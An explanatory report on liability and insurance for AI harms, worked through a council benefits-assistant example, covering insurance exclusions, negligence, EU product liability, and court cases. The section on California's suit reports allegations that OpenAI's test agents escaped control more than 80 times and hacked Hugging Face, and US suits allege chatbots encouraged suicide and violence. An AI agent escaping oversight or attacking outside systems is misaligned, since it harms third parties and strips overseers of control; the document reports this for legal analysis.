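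These three forms may not affect the benefits firm much, because a missed payment is neither an injury nor damage to property. The firm is more likely to rely on professional liability insurance, which covers mistakes in providing a service. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are becoming more common in those policies too. The insurer W. R. Berkley has a particularly broad exclusion that applies to professional errors and claims against directors.

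It isn't clear how many customers have lost cover. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had filed to use the standard forms or their own equivalents by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion but doesn't show which policies include it. A lawyer told Jergler in July that actual use might not become clear until customers renewed their policies.

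British firms may find it easier than US firms to get insurance that covers AI. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some UK insurers are adding explicit cover for AI to their main business policies, while US insurers still focus on excluding it.

The firm should compare its insurance policy with its council contract. *What construction companies should know*, which the insurance broker Gallagher wrote for a different industry, recommends checking whether an insurer has added an exclusion and whether existing contracts assume cover that no longer exists. The firm should also look for an exclusion for liability that arises only from a contract. Such exclusions are common, and one could leave the firm uninsured for the promise that made it owe £510,000.

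### What specialist AI policies cover

A small market in AI insurance has developed to fill these gaps. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, examined what insurers publicly offer, including these products:

| Seller | Product | Published details |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | aiSure | Backs a guarantee that an AI supplier gives its customers about performance; available since 2018 |
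| Armilla | AI liability insurance | Covers risks including invented answers; limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | AI liability insurance | Covers failures of AI agents up to $50 million; linked to an audit against AIUC's own standard |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | AI liability insurance for small businesses | Launched in March 2026 |

One study compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 AI-related threats and found a public position on coverage for 461 of the 1,430 possible pairs. In 53% of those 461 pairs the seller claimed to cover the threat, in 28% the position was unclear, and in 20% the wording excluded the threat. Sellers of most products claimed to cover answers invented by AI, among other threats.

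These figures are based on marketing materials, and Leung and colleagues warn that a count based on policy wording would show much less cover. The firm should ask for the full wording, including the excess (the part of each loss it must pay itself).

The faulty update shows the biggest gap in insurance coverage. Insurers can usually pay for one customer's loss because most others don't have a loss at the same time. But if thousands of insured companies use the same model, one bad update could lead to thousands of claims at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this combined loss.

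Three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The paper, whose contributors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, advises insurers for now to exclude losses caused by failures at these suppliers, including invented answers and model defects. Under that exclusion, an insurer might refuse the firm's £510,000 claim, although this is the loss the firm most needs to insure.

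The outcome could depend on the firm's records. Trout and colleagues point out that, without proper logs, it is often impossible to tell whether the model or the customer's own settings caused a loss. If the firm deletes its logs after seven days, it may be unable to show that an error came from its own rule library, which the policy would cover, rather than from the model.

### Whether premiums reward safer practice

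An insurer calculates a premium from estimates of an incident's cost, its probability and how much the customer uses the system. Trout and colleagues propose adjusting the result for the system's safeguards, the industry and the chance of many claims at once, then dividing it by one minus the insurer's profit margin.

Suppose the firm has a 2% chance each year of having to pay £510,000. Its expected loss is £10,200 a year. With a 20% profit margin for the insurer and no other adjustments, the annual premium is £10,200 ÷ 0.8 = £12,750. Paying that may be sensible for a firm that could not survive the full loss. Insuring small, predictable losses that average £40,000 a year makes less sense, because the premium would be £50,000 at the same margin.

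Insurers in other industries give discounts for safety. Trout and colleagues cite discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance for customers with good security, and differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance based on engineers' reports. They recommend similar discounts for AI but don't show that these are already common.

A 25% discount would save the firm about £3,200 a year. That would cover the £3,000 cost of keeping its logs longer, but it would take nearly five years to cover the £15,000 check on Somali answers. A discount can therefore encourage cheap safeguards, but it won't pay for every worthwhile one.

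AI changes so quickly that past insurance claims are a poor guide to future ones. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to set prices partly by testing each customer's system, including by deliberately trying to make it fail. The firm could submit the results of its 3,000-question test. Insurers may not yet ask for much of this evidence. Nearly half of underwriters at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, according to one survey, but only one in five businesses in another survey reported having mature rules for autonomous agents.

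There is some evidence that insurers can improve safety. US insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to set standards for electrical equipment. In 1996, the organisation introduced a standard for a device that prevents electrical fires, and electrical codes later required the device. Home fires involving electrical faults fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although other improvements may explain part of the fall.

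Trout and colleagues offer weaker evidence that monitoring customers pays off. They note that the best quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market average. But they defined the best quarter as the insurers with the lowest payouts, so there would be a gap even if monitoring made no difference. The lead author also works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance and maintains one of the standards that the report compares.

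Insurance can also make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its mistakes. An excess reduces this problem. If the company had to pay the first £25,000 of any loss, it would still have a reason to test updates.

Making insurance compulsory wouldn't necessarily close the gaps. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that if many AI companies had to buy modest cover for a wide range of harms, insurers would exclude AI from existing policies and sell that cover separately. Companies would then hold more policies without necessarily being better protected against the largest losses.

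### Limits of contracts

A contract can't take away the rights of people who never agreed to it. The £90,000 cap applies between the firm and the model company. Liability law determines whether an injured claimant can sue either of them.

English law does, however, allow two parties to a contract to give a third party a right it can enforce. The council and the firm could promise up to £400, paid within 14 days, to each claimant who loses money because of a wrong answer. This would help claimants more than a larger indemnity for the council, which might keep the money.

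Payment doesn't undo the harm either. In every row of the table that divides the £600,000, the same 500 claimants received wrong answers.

A contract also cannot create bargaining power. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, summarises an argument by the academics Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh that large technology providers impose standard terms on most customers. These terms let the providers change or withdraw a service when they like and disclaim responsibility for how people use it. The firm finds the analysis persuasive but replies that negotiating a separate contract for every link in a constantly changing supply chain would be difficult to manage.

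Buyers can gain some bargaining power by acting together. The 12 councils that use the assistant could all require the same right to test updates, and the firm could then show the model company that its own largest customers insist on it. If the model company still refused, the councils could ask the firm to use an open-weight model, which would change only when the firm chose to update it.

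## What liability law leaves with the developer

Claimants can sue regardless of what the firm, the council and the model company agree among themselves, and liability law determines who has to compensate them. Depending on the claim, they may have to show that a company was careless (negligence) or only that its product was defective (strict product liability).

### Judge Hand's test for negligence

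In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand set out a test for how much care the law expects. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York harbour in 1944 and sank while the man in charge of it was ashore. Under Hand's test, a company that leaves out a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L), or B < P × L.

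Most precautions only reduce a risk, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected loss it prevents. The software that checks the benefits assistant's answers against official rules prevents £40,000 of losses a year. Suppose the firm has reduced the check's false alarms, so that it now costs £25,000 a year, including the extra phone calls. Because the check costs less than the losses it prevents, the firm has a duty to claimants to use it. If the firm launches the assistant without it, a claimant who loses money has a strong argument that the firm was careless.

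The firm must apply the test again to each further measure. A second check that cost another £25,000 and halved the remaining £40,000 loss would save only £20,000, so the firm would not be required to add it. Claimants would continue to lose £40,000 a year even though nobody had been negligent.

Courts rarely do this arithmetic. American juries usually consider what a reasonable person would have done, and English judges weigh similar factors without a formula. This is partly because the numbers are seldom good enough. The £40,000 depends on a guess that claimants act on 5% of wrong answers. By this arithmetic, the firm wouldn't have to run the check if the true figure were 3% or lower, and at 1% the check would prevent only £8,000 of losses.

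The test also treats a pound as equally valuable to everyone. A £400 loss counts the same for a large company as for a claimant who then can't pay her rent.

Liability law is least effective at deterring catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and a $50 million safeguard would remove the risk. The expected loss is $100 million, so the developer has a duty to add the safeguard. But a developer with $10 billion in assets can't pay more than that, so its own expected cost is only $10 million. It would expect to save money by leaving the safeguard out, even if a court was certain to find it negligent.

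To succeed in a negligence claim, a claimant must show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. English negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses, such as a missed payment. There is an exception when someone takes responsibility for information that another person reasonably relies on. A council that answers questions about its own benefits on its own website fits this exception better than the firm, since claimants may never have heard of the firm.

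A Canadian tribunal decided a similar case in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, although another page on the airline's website said the opposite. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the airline called the chatbot a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the passenger had no reason to check one part of the website against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages. The council is in much the same position as the airline. If it were held liable, it would have to rely on its contract to recover the money from the firm.

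### Strict product liability

Under strict product liability, an injured person has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. The manufacturer is then liable no matter how careful it was. American courts adopted this rule for ordinary products in the 1960s, partly because manufacturers can spread the cost of accidents across their customers.

In practice, strict liability is less strict for some defects than for others. If one car leaves the factory with a cracked brake, it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. If every car has the same badly designed brake, courts in many US states ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which involves much of Hand's comparison. Copies of an AI model are identical, so most claims about AI concern its design or warnings, where strict liability differs least from negligence.

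The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive. The revised directive explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

| Subject | Rule in the revised directive |
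|---|---|
| Updates | A developer can be liable for defects caused by updates it controls, or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update |
| Components | The maker of a defective component, such as a model, can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product |
| Evidence | A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the company refuses |
| Complex products | If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or its causal role once the claimant shows that it is likely |
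| Contracts | No contract term can exclude or cap what a company owes the injured person |
| Undiscoverable defects | A company escapes liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect |

These rules would still do little for most of the assistant's users. Under the directive, individuals can claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. A missed benefit payment is a purely financial loss, so it doesn't qualify by itself. The directive's recitals also state that information is not a product, so a developer could argue that a wrong answer is bad information rather than a fault in the software. Courts will have to decide to what extent that argument holds for AI.

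EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. They must mostly follow its wording, but they can make exceptions to the defence for undiscoverable defects. If a country misses the deadline, people there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A firm selling to an Irish council should therefore check the Irish legislation as well as the directive.

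### When somebody else misuses the system

A developer may argue that someone else caused the harm. Courts then ask whether that person's act broke the chain of responsibility, which generally depends on whether the act was foreseeable. A foreseeable act usually leaves the chain intact, especially if it is exactly what a precaution the developer failed to take should have prevented. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), young offenders escaped at night from an island where officers were supervising them, and damaged a yacht. Britain's highest court held that the Home Office could be liable, because the officers could have foreseen this result of careless supervision.

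The claimant who enters his wages and signs a lease based on the assistant's answer probably doesn't break the chain of causation, since the firm could easily predict this. A hacker who changes every deadline in the table might break it, but not if the firm had left the table open to anyone with the web address.

Under the EU directive, a company's liability to the injured person doesn't shrink because a third party also contributed to the harm, although a court can reduce compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

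Liability is hardest to assign when a user commits a violent crime. A woman has sued OpenAI in federal court in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plan and no obligation to alert anyone.

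A company with hundreds of millions of users can foresee that some of them will plan violence, but not which ones. It seems reasonable to expect safeguards against conversations in which users plan violence. A duty to warn a particular victim is harder to justify unless the conversation revealed a plan.

### The Munich ruling on Google's summaries

A German court has issued one of the clearest rulings so far on the defence that users know AI makes mistakes. Two related publishing companies complained about AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for one company's name with the German word for "scam", and the summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. The system had confused the publishers with other businesses.

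On 28 May 2026 Munich's regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making most of these claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The order is an interim injunction based on the publishers' right to their business reputation, so it awarded no damages and did not apply product liability law. The court did not need to find Google at fault.

German law treats an ordinary search engine leniently because it only points to other people's pages, which it can't be expected to check. The Munich court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and made connections that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google had introduced the system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also have compared each summary with the pages behind it.

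Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a chance to check a statement doesn't normally free the speaker from liability for it. The summary was also complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, the court said, so readers had little reason to check. The court added that the summaries would be much less useful than Google claimed if users had to check every link.

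Disclaimers might still limit a company's liability, because the court did not have to decide what a prominent warning would have changed. It also left open whether a company's duty to check a summary begins only after someone complains. The publishers had complained in February, by email and then through Google's form, and a search eight days after their first complaint still produced a similar summary.

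Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) reports that Google will appeal. Other German courts have reached similar results under different laws, including a higher court in Hamm whose case can go to the Federal Court of Justice. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) concludes that any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public is now responsible for the system's output. An interim ruling about business reputation can't support so broad a conclusion, but its reasoning about control fits the benefits firm well, because the firm chose the system and can compare each answer with the official table.

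### US suits over chatbot harms

American courts have many more chatbot cases but have decided much less. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did so in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight suits mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful. The alleged harms include encouraging suicide, violence and delusions, and giving dangerous medical advice. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent.

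Private plaintiffs have brought negligence claims. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents some of them, announced new suits in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. California's courts are handling many of the private cases together. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, in which parents allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping their daughter alive.

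These are all allegations. OpenAI told the states that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it. The private plaintiffs will have to prove that the chatbot contributed to each death or injury, which is difficult when the person was already ill or in distress.

An earlier case suggests that such claims can survive a motion to dismiss. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's suit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her 14-year-old son had used before he killed himself. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

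The states' approach avoids some of these difficulties because a claim about deception concerns what the company told the public. The approach also makes safety promises risky, since a firm that advertises its assistant as "always accurate" gives claimants and regulators an easier case than a firm that publishes its error rate.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the tests in which its agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face. The suit claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, an interference with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires the state to show that a particular Californian lost money.

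The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed safeguards for the tests, ran them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls.

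According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If a court accepts the figure, incidents before July would help show that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack, while later ones would be more relevant to whether the danger continues.

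California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks the return of improperly obtained money, the surrender of any resulting profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. They could be far larger if it counted each person misled by a safety promise. Either way, the orders may matter more than the money because they could change how OpenAI tests its next model.

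OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). But the complaint alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation.

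The argument about other labs could help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it is hard to reconcile with any claim that the danger was unforeseeable, since a competent developer should expect a problem that every lab has identified. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other organisations had also sued OpenAI, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, under the same law, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). No court has yet decided whether the allegations in either suit are true.

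### Europe's dispute over separate AI rules

The EU's product liability rules would probably not help Hugging Face. They compensate only individuals and cover only products on the market or in service, whereas OpenAI was still testing its models. Hugging Face would have to rely on national negligence law or a similar claim.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people get evidence and prove that a company's fault caused their harm, but it would not have made developers strictly liable. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

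On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament split over whether to bring back AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that Socialist and Green members called for new legislation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, from the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force.

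The AI Act can prevent harm, but it is a poor substitute for a right to compensation. The Munich court found that the Act lets an affected person complain to a regulator and leaves claims for other remedies to other laws. Political opinion is also less clearly divided than the debate suggested. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, included the centre-right MEP Axel Voss among those who see gaps in the law.

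### Strict liability for advanced AI

Supporters of strict liability want the developers of the most capable models to pay for the harm those models cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. US law already imposes strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting with explosives. Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should extend the rule to training and deploying advanced AI.

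Strict liability would spare courts from deciding which safeguards a developer should have used, a subject the developer knows far more about. It also covers the losses that negligence law leaves with the victims. In the benefits example, the firm would have to pay the remaining £40,000 a year, so it would have a reason to look for a cheap measure that no court would have thought of. It might also decide that some uses are too dangerous to sell.

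Strict liability can't make a developer pay more than it owns, even if a disaster costs more. Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages in smaller cases where the same behaviour could have led to an uninsurable catastrophe. A developer would then pay for part of the larger risk while it was still in business. But courts would have to estimate that risk, and such estimates are very uncertain.

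Opponents object that a developer would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the assistant helps claimants obtain £2 million they would otherwise have missed, and the council pays the firm £150,000 a year for a service that costs £100,000 to run. If the firm also had to pay for £80,000 of errors, it would lose £30,000 a year and withdraw. Claimants would then miss out on the £2 million, which is far more than they lose to errors now. Schneier, who favours holding companies responsible for what their AI systems say, accepts that liability could make many current uses of AI agents unprofitable.

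Critics can also point out that the rule doesn't specify who should pay. If the model company, the firm and the council all contributed to a wrong answer, a court still has to divide the damages among them.

### Whether liability discourages investigation

Both rules affect how hard developers look for risks. Under negligence law, a risk register can become evidence against the firm that wrote it. An entry reading "the assistant may give a wrong appeal deadline" proves that the firm knew of the risk, so a cautious manager might prefer not to write it down. The law partly counters this incentive by also holding companies responsible for risks they should have known about.

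Suppose there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a hidden fault that would cost claimants £100,000. Looking for it costs £5,000, and repairing it would cost another £2,000. Under strict liability, the firm expects to pay £10,000 if it doesn't look and £5,200 if it does, so it looks. Under negligence law, claimants would have to prove that the firm should have found the fault. If they succeeded only three times in ten, not looking would cost the firm an expected £3,000, which is less than the cost of looking.

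The difference disappears if courts reliably treat a failure to test as negligence. If the firm didn't test, it would then expect to pay the same £10,000 as under strict liability.

Under strict liability, a developer gains by finding and repairing faults but not by disclosing them, because its records could help claimants prove that the assistant caused their losses. In the US, evidence that a company knew of a danger and ignored it can also lead to punitive damages. A developer might therefore investigate thoroughly but keep quiet about near misses that would have warned others. Confidential reporting to a regulator could reduce this problem under either rule.

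### Bills in the US Congress

Some federal proposals would expand developers' liability, and others would limit it. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. People harmed by an AI system could sue its developer in federal court over a defective design or inadequate warnings, and the developer could not use contract terms to make users give up that right.

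The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect some developers from lawsuits over AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use to serve their clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and known failures and keep it up to date. It would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. This would reward developers for disclosing faults, but a client harmed by a bad answer might be able to sue only the professional.

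Senators from both parties have recently called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Criminal liability could deter executives whom a fine would not. But if it depended on what they knew, it would also give them a stronger reason to avoid being warned in writing. A law could counter this by making it an offence to run dangerous tests without monitoring them, even if no one had reported a problem.
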